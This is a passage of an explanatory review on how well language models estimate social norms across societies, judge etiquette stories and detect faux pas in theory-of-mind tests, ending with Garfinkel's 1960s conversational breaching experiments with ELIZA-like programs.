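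Three models rated reading in church well below people's average. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these models treated reading as a solitary activity that disturbs a service, while people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. Running at a football game may have a similar explanation, since it is normal for the players and odd for anyone else. In both cases, the rating depends on a detail that the phrase leaves out. A model could therefore have learned the norms of conduct in church and still differ from people because it interpreted "reading" differently.

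Strimling and colleagues speculate that such errors may reflect a limit on what a program can learn from text alone. Some of their own results count against this. GPT-5's rating of reading in class was within 0.2 points of people's, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 5.7 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.9 points too low. Since GPT-5 also learned largely from text, the text must contain enough information to get this case right. The limit is more plausible for the last two rows, where all four models erred in the same direction by at least 1.5 points. People disapprove of mumbling in general, but at the cinema it is better than talking aloud, and none of the models' ratings seems to reflect this much. The researchers suspect that films and novels show kissing at the movies more often from the couple's point of view than from that of the person sitting behind them.

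The models also tend to make similar errors across the whole list. For each pair of models, Strimling and colleagues correlated the errors on all 555 scenarios, taking into account whether each estimate was too high or too low. The correlations ran from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Chance in the human ratings explains some of this, because if the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually lenient, every model will look too strict on it. But a rough calculation from the standard error suggests that this adds only about 0.1 to each correlation, and that most of the similarity comes from the models themselves.

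Shared errors can make one model less reliable for checking another. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, might approve a mistaken judgement about mumbling at the cinema because it makes the same mistake.

### Do the models know the norm better than people do?

In the comparison with individuals, the models estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose Americans on average rate a phone call at a family dinner at 4. Daniel's mother rates it 2, and his sister, who takes calls at dinner, rates it 6. Both may know that opinion is divided and averages about 4. If a researcher had asked them to guess the average, each would have had an error of 0, but she asked for their own opinions, so each has an error of 2.

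The published figures allow an estimate of how large this effect is. A standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, so the typical spread of opinion about a scenario is

*s* = 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0

If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen person's distance from the average is on average

*s* × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6

Someone who knew every average exactly, but gave personal ratings that varied as much as other people's do, would therefore have an error of about 1.6. That is roughly twice the error of any of the models, even though none of it comes from not knowing the averages. If the same person reported the averages instead, rounded to whole numbers as the scale requires, the error would be about 0.25, lower than that of every model.

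The figure of 1.6 is approximate. The standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.53, so people agreed almost completely about some scenarios and hardly at all about others, and ratings near the ends of the scale cannot be normally distributed. The number of ratings is also slightly uncertain. If 555 people each rated 50 of the 555 scenarios, there should be 50 ratings per scenario rather than 40, which would raise the estimate to about 1.8. No plausible correction would lower the estimate to 0.7 or 0.8.

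The comparison favoured the models more than people, because the models were told to estimate the average answer. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thought that it if anything favoured people, because the right answers are by definition what people typically say. That helps people as a group but does little for any one of them, since a person with an unusual opinion moves the average only slightly and is then marked down for her distance from it.

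Strimling and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that people who rate how appropriate something is are mainly reporting what they think the shared norm is, and only secondarily what they would like it to be. On this view, Daniel's mother gives 2 because she believes the shared norm is against phone calls at dinner. Her rating and the model's are then both estimates of that norm, and the model's is more accurate. They cite psychological research suggesting that people routinely try to infer what others think when they make social judgements.

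The reply is partly right. The instructions asked how appropriate the behaviour is, and a person who loves whistling can still report that one doesn't whistle in church. But the reply supports the headline claim only if nearly all the disagreement between people comes from mistakes about the norm, and some of it clearly doesn't. When Santy and colleagues asked whether it is all right to tell a woman what to do, men and women differed, and not simply because the men had misjudged public opinion. People also use scales differently. One person may give 0 or 9 to nearly everything while another stays between 3 and 6, and both would get large errors even if they put all the acts in the right order. Strimling and colleagues could have reduced that problem by calculating a correlation for each person, as they did for the models, but for people they reported only the absolute errors.

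The 2025 figures show that the models estimated the average American rating very well, but not that ordinary Americans would estimate it worse. Strimling and colleagues proposed testing this next by giving people the same instruction as the models and having them guess the average. The same group published a journal article on the subject in 2026, in which they report that models estimate American norms more accurately than most human participants do.

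Haggstrom also objected to a blog post in which three of the researchers inferred a model's inclination to follow norms from its knowledge of them. The ratings measure only knowledge, and people often break norms they know.

### Ninety societies

People in Lagos and Seoul might judge Daniel's call at dinner quite differently. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models can estimate such differences. The human ratings came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations between July 2023 and May 2024. The 150 scenarios resemble those of the American study, but the scale runs from −2.5 to +2.5. The prompt was nearly the same, but it named a society and asked for the average rating its respondents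 would give.

The researchers first ran GPT-5 and looked for patterns. They then registered two predictions publicly before testing three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first prediction was that the models would make societies look too similar. To measure this, they took one scenario at a time and calculated

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies ÷ SD of the survey averages across societies

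where SD is the standard deviation. A value of 1 would mean that the model spreads the societies out as widely as the survey does. The average over the 150 scenarios was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. So if respondents in two countries differed by a full point about kissing in a park, a model would typically put them less than half a point apart. Part of the spread in the survey is sampling noise, but removing it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

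A model could understate all the differences between societies and still rank them correctly, so Eriksson and colleagues tested the ranking separately. For each scenario, they correlated each model's estimates with the survey averages across the societies. The estimates only weakly predicted which societies are stricter about a given act. The average correlation was 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 0.23 and 0.27 for the other models, while even perfect estimates would have reached only about 0.90 because of noise in the survey.

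Within a single society, the same models did well. Their estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey averages at between 0.83 and 0.87. The two results are compatible because societies agree about a great deal. If respondents nearly everywhere rate shouting in anger below talking, a model can get a high correlation for both Vietnam and Mexico by giving much the same answers for each. A high correlation in one country is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything specific to that country. Similarly, the American result shows that GPT-4.5 could estimate how Americans rate 555 acts, but much of what it had learned may not have been specific to Americans.

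Within a society, the models' ratings varied across the scenarios between 1.3 and 1.6 times as widely as respondents' ratings did, so the models exaggerated the difference between good and bad behaviour. They also understated the differences between countries, which therefore can't be explained just by a tendency to avoid extreme numbers.

### Where people write the differences down

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, against 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours was nearly the same for the other models. These results suggest that a current model could predict roughly where a couple should avoid kissing in public, but would be poor at predicting where Daniel's phone call would cause the most offence.

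Eriksson and colleagues found that the models were most accurate on behaviours that respondents often called vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Their second registered prediction, that accuracy would rise with vulgarity even after allowing for how much societies differ, held for all three newer models, with partial correlations of about 0.5. They suggest that people discuss cultural differences in vulgar behaviour more openly, so more of those differences appear in the text models learn from. For example, travel guides warn about kissing in the street, but hardly anyone writes about which countries are slightly less welcoming of chatting in a waiting room.

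If that explanation is right, models are less likely to pick up background expectancies from text, since these are the expectations people are least likely to write down. But there were only 15 behaviours, and kissing and flirting have other things in common besides being vulgar, so the researchers are right to call the explanation provisional.

### Could the prompts or the samples be to blame?

Prompting in English may understate how well a model can match a country's judgements. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in the language of the local survey for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. The correlations across societies rose by between 0.04 and 0.12, and the models' answers recovered between 22% and 69% of the spread that had been missing in English. Some of that gain may be spurious, because changing the language can change how a model uses the scale, regardless of which country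 the prompt names. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, using a country's own language made the added differences between countries more accurate for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clean test because respondents in both had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between those two countries in English or Arabic.

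A more serious worry is that the human respondents were not representative of their countries. On average 70% were students, and their mean age was 28. A model that correctly estimated what Turks in general think could score worse because Turkish students think differently. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' own ratings. The correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. On questions that also appear in nationally representative surveys, such as belief in God, the samples ranked countries much as those surveys did, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. The averages for individual countries may well be inaccurate, but the samples seem good enough to support the main finding.

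The experiments cannot show whether the models did so badly because they lack the knowledge or because they have some of it but fail to turn it into numbers.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individuals again, and the models' lead was much smaller. GPT-5 had outperformed 99.1% of the Americans in the earlier study, but here it came closer to the average than 55% of respondents did, taking the mean over the 90 societies. The figure was 46% for GPT-5.4, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. As before, the respondents were at a disadvantage because they gave personal opinions while the model estimated the average, yet in the typical society about half of them did better than GPT-5.

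Ignorance of other cultures is only part of the reason. The models also exaggerate the contrast between good and bad acts, and all four were stricter overall, rating behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did. Their average errors of 0.68 to 0.93 are nearly twice as large in proportion to the scale as those in the American study, because this scale is five points wide instead of nine. The share of people that each model outperformed also varied between societies, from 5% to 94% for GPT-5. A claim that models judge norms better than people in one country, or even on one rating scale, therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

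The models were less accurate in poorer countries too. The correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in Western societies and from 0.76 to 0.79 in African ones. Respondents in less developed countries tended to have more unusual profiles and to distinguish less sharply between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Once Eriksson and colleagues allowed for both, most of the link between development and accuracy disappeared. A shortage of African text may also explain part of the gap.

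Most everyday questions to a chatbot do not mention a country, so the researchers also tested prompts that named no society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. However, these default ratings were not especially close to American respondents' own ratings. Depending on the model, respondents in between 3 and 23 other societies matched the default ratings better.

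Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models could track changes in norms, by asking them to estimate ratings for twenty years ago as well as for today. The estimates could be compared with an earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, that covered 26 of the societies and 120 of the scenarios. Respondents had become more permissive of 56% of the acts, so always answering that norms had loosened would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, but the other three models did worse than that simple rule, at 46% to 52%.

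### From ratings to stories

People seldom ask a chatbot for a number between −2.5 and +2.5. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural format. It gave models 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme and measured how closely their advice matched the advice of the programme's guests. But a listener who writes in for advice has already noticed that something is wrong, so the test has little bearing on whether a model would notice it.

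*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for breaches. Its benchmark contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael goes to dinner at his friend Tom's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story doesn't mention a country, but if the dinner is in Egypt, he has made a mistake. According to the benchmark, a guest there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. The model has to answer yes, no or neutral when asked whether what Michael did was acceptable.

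The design is useful because Rao and colleagues varied how much help the model received. It might get only the word "Egypt", or "Egypt" and a general value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the actual rule of thumb about leaving some food.

Given only the country, the three best models got between 51% and 56% of the answers right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding the value raised the best scores to between 59% and 63%. With the rule, GPT-4 reached 88%, although it had an advantage because Rao and colleagues had used it to write the stories. So GPT-4 could apply a norm to a story fairly reliably, but it often could not produce the norm from the name of the country. Emelin and colleagues had found a similar but smaller improvement when they printed the norm next to the act.

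People did better than the models, but very few took part. Two graduate students from India judged 480 stories with the rule provided and got 96% right. For the version that gave the country and the value, Rao and colleagues recruited three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea, who got 92% right on twelve stories about their own country. Rao and colleagues do not claim that people in general know the etiquette of 75 countries, and these results do not show it. A Korean reader might do no better than the models at spotting Michael's mistake, which an Egyptian reader would probably notice.

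The most useful result for studying breaches is that accuracy differed between the three answers. When told only the country, the five best models correctly judged, on average, about 75% of the stories in which a character followed the local norm and 43% of those in which a character violated it. Giving them the rule of thumb raised these figures to 94% and 85%. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards agreement. A model that tends to answer yes will do well on good behaviour and badly on breaches, and a single accuracy figure would hide this. The scale studies could not have detected it either, because their models gave a number rather than a verdict.

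The models did worst on the neutral stories, getting only 42% right even when given the rule. Not all of these errors should count against them, because the category is strange. In one neutral story, set in Mexico, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Most people would surely call this acceptable, but the benchmark marks that answer wrong because the relevant rule is about complimenting the food.

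The models in this test are several generations old, and newer ones may have learned far more etiquette. Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that describes each country's customs for outsiders. Such websites explain rules about leaving food on the plate, so any model trained on enough of the web has had the chance to learn them. The newer models that Eriksson and colleagues tested still did badly on the acts of talking and reading the newspaper, which guides for visitors have little reason to cover.

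## Can models spot a tactless remark in a story?

Michael's empty plate was a mistake because of a custom that a whole country shares, but other breaches depend on what one person knows. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives the example of a guest who tells her hosts that she likes cakes except for apple pie. The remark is harmless if they have baked a cheesecake, but if they have baked an apple pie, she has committed a faux pas without knowing it.

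Psychologists use stories like this to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. Stone and colleagues developed a faux pas test in 1998 for adults with damage to the brain's frontal lobes. In 1999, Baron-Cohen and colleagues followed with a children's version, which they used to study autism. The children's version has ten faux pas stories and ten matching control items. A child earns a point for a faux pas story only by answering all four questions about it correctly. Children aged nine to eleven averaged 8.2 points out of ten.

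### The toy aeroplane and the toy car

In one story, James gives Richard a toy aeroplane for his birthday. A few months later, James drops it while they are playing with it. Richard tells him not to worry and adds, "I never liked it anyway. Someone gave it to me for my birthday." In the matching control story, Simon gives Robert a toy car and later drops it, and Robert tells him not to worry because it was only an accident.

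The tester first asks whether anyone in the story said something they shouldn't have. The correct answer is yes for the aeroplane story and no for the car story. A model that answers no for the aeroplane story may have missed that James would be hurt, or may have recognised the hurt without treating it as anyone's fault. A model that answers yes for the car story has wrongly identified a remark as tactless.

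Next, the tester asks what the person should not have said. A model that answers yes to the first question and then quotes "Don't worry" is right that someone was tactless but has picked the wrong remark. The car story contains no tactless remark, so a model that quotes something has accepted the question's false assumption.

The third question, about what James gave Richard, only checks whether the respondent followed the story. If a model gets this wrong, its other mistakes are weak evidence about its grasp of manners.

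The last question is whether Richard remembered that James had given him the aeroplane. He did not, but the story doesn't state this. Readers infer it because people don't normally tell a friend to his face that they dislike his present, and because "someone" would be a strange way to refer to a giver who is standing there. A model that answers yes has either read a forgetful remark as a deliberate insult or confused what the reader knows with what Richard remembers. For the car, the expected answer is yes, although the published question swaps the names and asks about a car that Robert gave Simon.

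The story doesn't state the expectation about presents, but the first question prompts the model to look for an offence. At best, the test therefore measures whether a model can identify a breach when asked, not how it would handle one as a participant.

### A children's test for fourteen models

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) gave the twenty published stories to 14 models, including ChatGPT, GPT-3 and several versions of Google's T5. They began with the first question alone and let the models answer freely. ChatGPT's answers contained the correct verdict for 18 of the 20 stories, but the two markers, a language researcher and a clinical psychologist, classed all 20 as equivocal. ChatGPT would give an answer, then make a plausible case for the opposite one, while sounding perceptive. The researchers warned of the "ELIZA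 effect", named after the early conversation program, in which people read understanding into a fluent reply.

They then asked all four questions in a stricter form. For the first and last questions, the models had to answer only "yes" or "no" and choose the more probable answer if in doubt. The table shows how many stories out of ten each model got right.

| Model | Was there an offence? | Which remark? | Story check | Did the speaker know? | All four | Controls: was there an offence? | Controls: all four |
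|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other eight models scored zero on whole stories. Even the best models got only four, about half as many as the children.

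ChatGPT answered each question correctly for at least six of the ten stories but got only three stories entirely right. If its mistakes had all fallen on the same stories, it would have got six entirely right. It sometimes identified an offence but missed the speaker's ignorance, or the other way round. This suggests that it answered the four questions separately rather than from a single interpretation of the story, although ten stories are too few to be sure.

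The controls matter most for the last two rows. Flan-T5-large found an offence in nine of the ten faux pas stories, more than any other model, but it also found one in every control story, as did T5-11b. Their high scores on the first question are therefore not evidence that they could detect an offence.

The zeros on whole control stories mainly show that the models accepted a false assumption, which is a less serious failure than the scores suggest. When the researchers asked which remark was improper, every model except ChatGPT picked an arbitrary line or made one up, sometimes after correctly answering that nobody had said anything wrong. The clinical answer sheet marks this question as not relevant for control stories. ChatGPT did better because the researchers had used its website, where earlier messages stayed in the conversation and helped keep its answers consistent. They discovered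 this when they later tested it through OpenAI's programming interface.

Shapira and colleagues also asked four of the models to write new faux pas stories with matching controls. GPT-3 wrote ten stories, none of which contained a real faux pas. ChatGPT wrote eight that did, but each one stated outright what the speaker didn't know. In one, a woman at a dinner party calls somebody the most annoying person she has ever met, "not realizing that the woman was one of the guests". When the researchers asked for a version without such explanations, ChatGPT either returned the story unchanged or removed the explanation entirely, so that the reader didn't know the woman was there either. Richard's story works because the reader knows who gave the present and can tell from Richard's words that he has forgotten.

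The researchers say that twenty stories are enough to show that a model is struggling but too few to rank one model above another.

### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known results in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test. They recruited 1,907 people across all their experiments, 51 of whom took the faux pas test. This test used the ten published stories and five new ones, with no control stories. Each model took it in 15 separate sessions.

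Strachan and colleagues counted only the last question, about what the speaker knew. They did this after noticing that several people had answered no to the first question because they didn't want to blame anyone. One participant wrote that the speaker had said nothing wrong because he forgot. The official answer was yes, but the participant's view of forgetfulness seems reasonable.

GPT-4 matched or beat people on every other test but did clearly worse than them at spotting tactless remarks. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three, did better than people, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

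In one story, Jill has moved house and just put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. GPT-4 recognised that such remarks would hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it replied that the story didn't make this clear. Nearly all of the two GPT models' errors were of this kind. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

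GPT-4 was literally right, because the story doesn't say what Lisa knew. People answer no because they assume that a best friend wouldn't knowingly insult Jill's new curtains. GPT-4's reply is a little like those of Garfinkel's student Ray, but Ray was only pretending not to understand. Strachan and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 could make the inference at all.

The researchers considered three hypotheses. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce the right explanation among others but be unable to rank them, which the researchers compared to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay. Or it might identify the likeliest explanation but not commit to it, which they called hyperconservatism.

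To find out, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. If GPT-4 could not make the inference, the new wording should not help, and if it could not rank the explanations, it should present them as equally plausible. GPT-4 chose "didn't know" every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%.

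This is inconclusive because "didn't know" was the right answer to every story, so a model that always chose it would have got full marks without reading the stories. To fix this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael, who was an awkward, poetry-writing boy at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she remembers him. The researchers asked whether Amanda was more likely to have known who he was or not.

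In a new sample, 900 people each judged one version of one story. They chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. GPT-4's answers shifted in the same directions, so it was using the remark rather than giving a stock answer. It was also much more likely than people to answer that it couldn't tell, doing so in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version, compared with 28 of 303 for people. That is arguably the better answer, since asking for the bar gives no evidence about Amanda's memory.

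The experiments support the third explanation fairly well. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop it stating things without evidence, but they did not test this. The overall pattern of results stayed the same when they gave credit for any reply that mentioned the right explanation as a possibility, so GPT-4 was doing more than adding "perhaps" to correct answers. It could pick out the most likely explanation when asked to compare, but often did not mention it in response to the original wording.

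Later summaries tend to leave this out. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports only that GPT-4 was significantly worse than people at identifying faux pas.

### Hits and false alarms

The three endings changed the interpretation of LLaMA2-70B's score even more. In the original test, the right answer to the last question was always no, and LLaMA2-70B nearly always gave it. In the new test, it chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, so the ending had some effect on its answers. But the researchers found no reliable difference between its answers when Amanda asked for the bar and when she asked about Michael's poetry. Its high score on the original test seems to have come largely from a tendency to answer that the character didn't know.

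The first question is whether somebody said something they shouldn't have. A yes is a hit if the story contains a faux pas and a false alarm if it doesn't.

| | Hits: faux pas version | False alarms: neutral version | Hits minus false alarms | Yes when the remark implied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 64 points | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 85 points | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 29 points | 88% |
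| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

All three models spotted every tactless remark, while people missed some. GPT-4 distinguished stories with a tactless remark from neutral ones better than people did, but LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish them at all. It reported an offensive remark even in a neutral story where Amanda only asked the way to the bar.

The last column is less useful as a count of false alarms because its stories may not be harmless. Asking a grown man whether he still writes poetry could embarrass him if he would rather everyone forgot his school days, and 30% of people did see something wrong in stories of this type. A control story needs to be harmless as well as different from the faux pas story.

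LLaMA2-70B found too many offences, whereas the models in the NORMAD etiquette test approved of too many breaches. In both cases the models erred by saying yes, since the first test asked whether someone had said something tactless and the second asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. If the models tended to agree whatever the question, as Rao and colleagues suspected of the NORMAD models, neither result shows that they were too strict or too lenient about manners. A tester could check this by asking both questions about the same stories.

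### From 60% to 92%

GPT-4's low score also depended on the instructions. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, gave models the adult version of the test in English and German. They told the models to choose the single most likely answer, be brief and take the characters' perspective. GPT-4 got 92% of the available points in both languages. Holl-Etten and colleagues report that it had got about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' experiment. Adults without autism or a similar condition had scored 95% in an earlier study.

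Holl-Etten and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, scored six questions per story instead of one, and recorded hedging separately instead of deducting marks for it. (Up to 42% of GPT-4's answers contained a word such as "maybe".) Crediting hedged answers had made little difference to Strachan and colleagues' results, so the instruction to commit to one answer probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies, which fits the hyperconservatism explanation.

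The 92% score doesn't count false alarms either, because all the points came from the faux pas stories. A model could find an offence in all ten control stories in the adult test without losing any points.

The same study included a subtler test, the Social Stories Questionnaire. In one story, Linda opens the door to an old friend she has not seen for five years, who remarks that Linda has a few more lines on her face. The respondent decides whether anything in the passage could have upset someone and, if so, picks out the remark. GPT-4 found 63% of the upsetting remarks in English and 67% in German, while GPT-3.5 found only 20% in English and 28% in German. In earlier samples, neurotypical men found 60% and neurotypical women 70%. Because people miss about a third of these remarks, the test still has room to distinguish good models from very good ones, which the aeroplane story may no longer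 do. But it too gives no points for correctly identifying harmless passages.

### What about newer models?

Although Holl-Etten and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2026, they collected their data in November 2023. The newest faux pas results seem to come from *CogToM* (2026), in which Tong, Yue and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on 46 kinds of task. The faux pas task has 127 questions, each with four possible answers, and every story in it contains a faux pas. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on the group of tasks that covers faux pas, sarcasm, lies and jokes, but the paper gives individual models' faux pas scores only as points on a chart.

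GPT-5.1's answers to the faux pas questions matched those of at least one of two human annotators on 98% of the questions and those of both on 91%. The annotators agreed with each other on 93%, so GPT-5.1 was about as close to them as they were to each other. However, GPT-5.1 had written most of these questions, working from the researchers' examples, and had supplied the answers at the same time, so the figures measure how good its answer key was. Another model, or GPT-5.1 tested on stories it didn't write, might do worse.

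*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports a closely related test, in which GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini were given stories about white lies, misunderstandings, sarcasm and similar matters. GPT-5 explained every story correctly, and the others made only a few mistakes. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't seen the flour.

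None of this replaces a faux pas test with controls. No published study appears to report both hits and false alarms on faux pas stories for any model from 2025 or 2026, including the leading models of October 2026. These models would probably score very well on hits, given GPT-4's results in 2023. Their false-alarm rate is harder to predict.

### Could the models have memorised the stories?

The toy aeroplane story has been in print since 1999 and its answers are easy to find, so both may well be in the models' training data. Strachan and colleagues wrote their five new stories partly to check for this, since a model relying on memory should do worse on them. GPT-3.5 did do worse, but it scored so badly on the published stories that familiarity can hardly have helped it. The researchers found no significant difference for GPT-4 or LLaMA2-70B.

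This is only weak reassurance. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between old and new stories with how well they fit no difference. A value of 1 favours neither, and the values were 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for LLaMA2-70B, so there is only slight evidence that familiarity made no difference. Strachan and colleagues also point out that the new stories follow the same plan as the old ones. Somebody always blunders without realising it, so a model that had learned this plan could answer without having memorised any particular story.

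GPT-4's mistakes are better evidence against simple memorisation. If it had reproduced the published answers, its output would have been that Richard didn't remember. GPT-4 often declined to give answers like this, even for stories that had been available for over two decades.

Holl-Etten and colleagues used German partly because the original English tests were more likely to be in the training data. GPT-4 scored the same in both languages, which is mild evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised answers. But the German version dates from 2004, so it could be in the training data too, and a model that has learned the English answers may be able to use them in German.

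Using a model to write new stories avoids published text, but ChatGPT's stories in 2023 stated what the speaker had failed to realise, which removes the hardest step for the reader. GPT-5.1 may no longer do this. Even so, a test written by one model may favour the kinds of faux pas that models can easily describe, and human reviewers who check each answer might not notice this bias.

### Small changes to familiar stories

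Another way to look for memorised patterns is to alter a well-known story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. The best-known examples use false belief tests, which are related to the faux pas test but simpler. Typically, Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves the room, and Ben moves it to a cupboard. Anna will look in the box, because she doesn't know about the move. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 could pass such tests and then fail after changes that seem trivial to people, such as making the box and the cupboard transparent, so that Anna can see the ball and will look in the cupboard. Ullman concluded that the model had not grasped the principle behind the stories.

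One reply is that people aren't reliable on the altered stories either. Strachan and colleagues gave the stories to GPT models and 757 people. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure therefore doesn't prove that it lacks something every person has. The researchers could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had not considered that someone can see into a transparent container.

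A second reply is that the models have improved. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case his original stories were now in the training data. On ten of their fourteen questions, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned before answering and 70% when it didn't. The other reasoning models, including GPT-5, scored 85% to 90%. On the remaining four questions, nearly every model scored zero.

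In one of those four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and while he is away Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest. This is presumably wrong because the flower is in plain view on top of the suitcase, so Adu would see it as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to somebody who can picture the room. That may be right, but relying on a familiar script would produce the same answer, and in the summary of its reasoning Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" before giving the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on these stories, so we don't know how many would have answered this one correctly.

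The reunion stories are the closest equivalent for faux pas, since changing one line makes Amanda's tactless remark harmless. GPT-4 handled that change well in 2023 but did badly on the altered false belief stories in the same study. One possible reason is that the altered line was something a character said, whereas the transparent box required the model to work out what a character could see. Tong and colleagues found a similar contrast among their 22 models, which did well on emotions and indirect meanings but had a median score of about 20% on tasks about what somebody else can see.

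## Can models recognise a breach inside a conversation?

In a faux pas story, the narrator tells the reader who gave the present. A conversation has no narrator, so Ray's friend could tell that something was wrong only from Ray's next remark, and he had to respond before he knew how the conversation would continue. Garfinkel studied breaches like this between people, and in the late 1960s he also tried them with a computer as one of the parties.

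### "Machine down"

Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program searched each message for keywords and answered from a script that matched keywords to replies. In the best-known script, DOCTOR, the word "mother" prompted a question about the user's family. If the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". DOCTOR imitated a type of psychotherapist who asks questions and reveals little, so its evasions seemed normal. Some users confided in it, including office workers who knew it was a program, and Weizenbaum attributed this to delusion.

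Garfinkel, who worked with some of Weizenbaum's collaborators at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, disagreed. He had already run experiments in which people asked a "counsellor" about their personal problems and treated the random yes or no answers as advice. When an answer puzzled them, they waited for a later one to explain it or asked another question to find out what the counsellor had in mind. Garfinkel thought ELIZA's users did the same. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that ELIZA supplied only half of each exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing without "the other violinist". Anyone could look up the rules that produced ELIZA's replies, but the replies made sense as conversation because the user took each one as an answer to what she had just typed, as people do with anybody they assume to be competent.

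Early in 1969, Garfinkel and his student William Korn ran trials at the University of California, Los Angeles, with LYRIC, a program for teaching physics and mathematics. They wrote conversational scripts meant to cause trouble. One of them, GABBER, answered "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", so a person who mentioned problems with his mother got a ridiculous reply. Two others, PERM01 and PERM02, chose their replies partly at random.

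They also made trouble from the human side. In a run called "Pause: Pausitives", Garfinkel typed little except "Uh", "Well", "Um" and rows of dots. LYRIC printed that it understood perfectly, asked him to say more, and asked whether he had always felt that way. He typed that he knew what he wanted to say, then paused again, and it printed "MY OPINION ISN'T IMPORTANT, MACHINE DOWN". The last two words seem to mean that the program had crashed or shut itself down. Several of the fifteen surviving runs ended like this. In another run, Korn typed the words of a Beatles song until the program apologised and returned control to its "supervisor".

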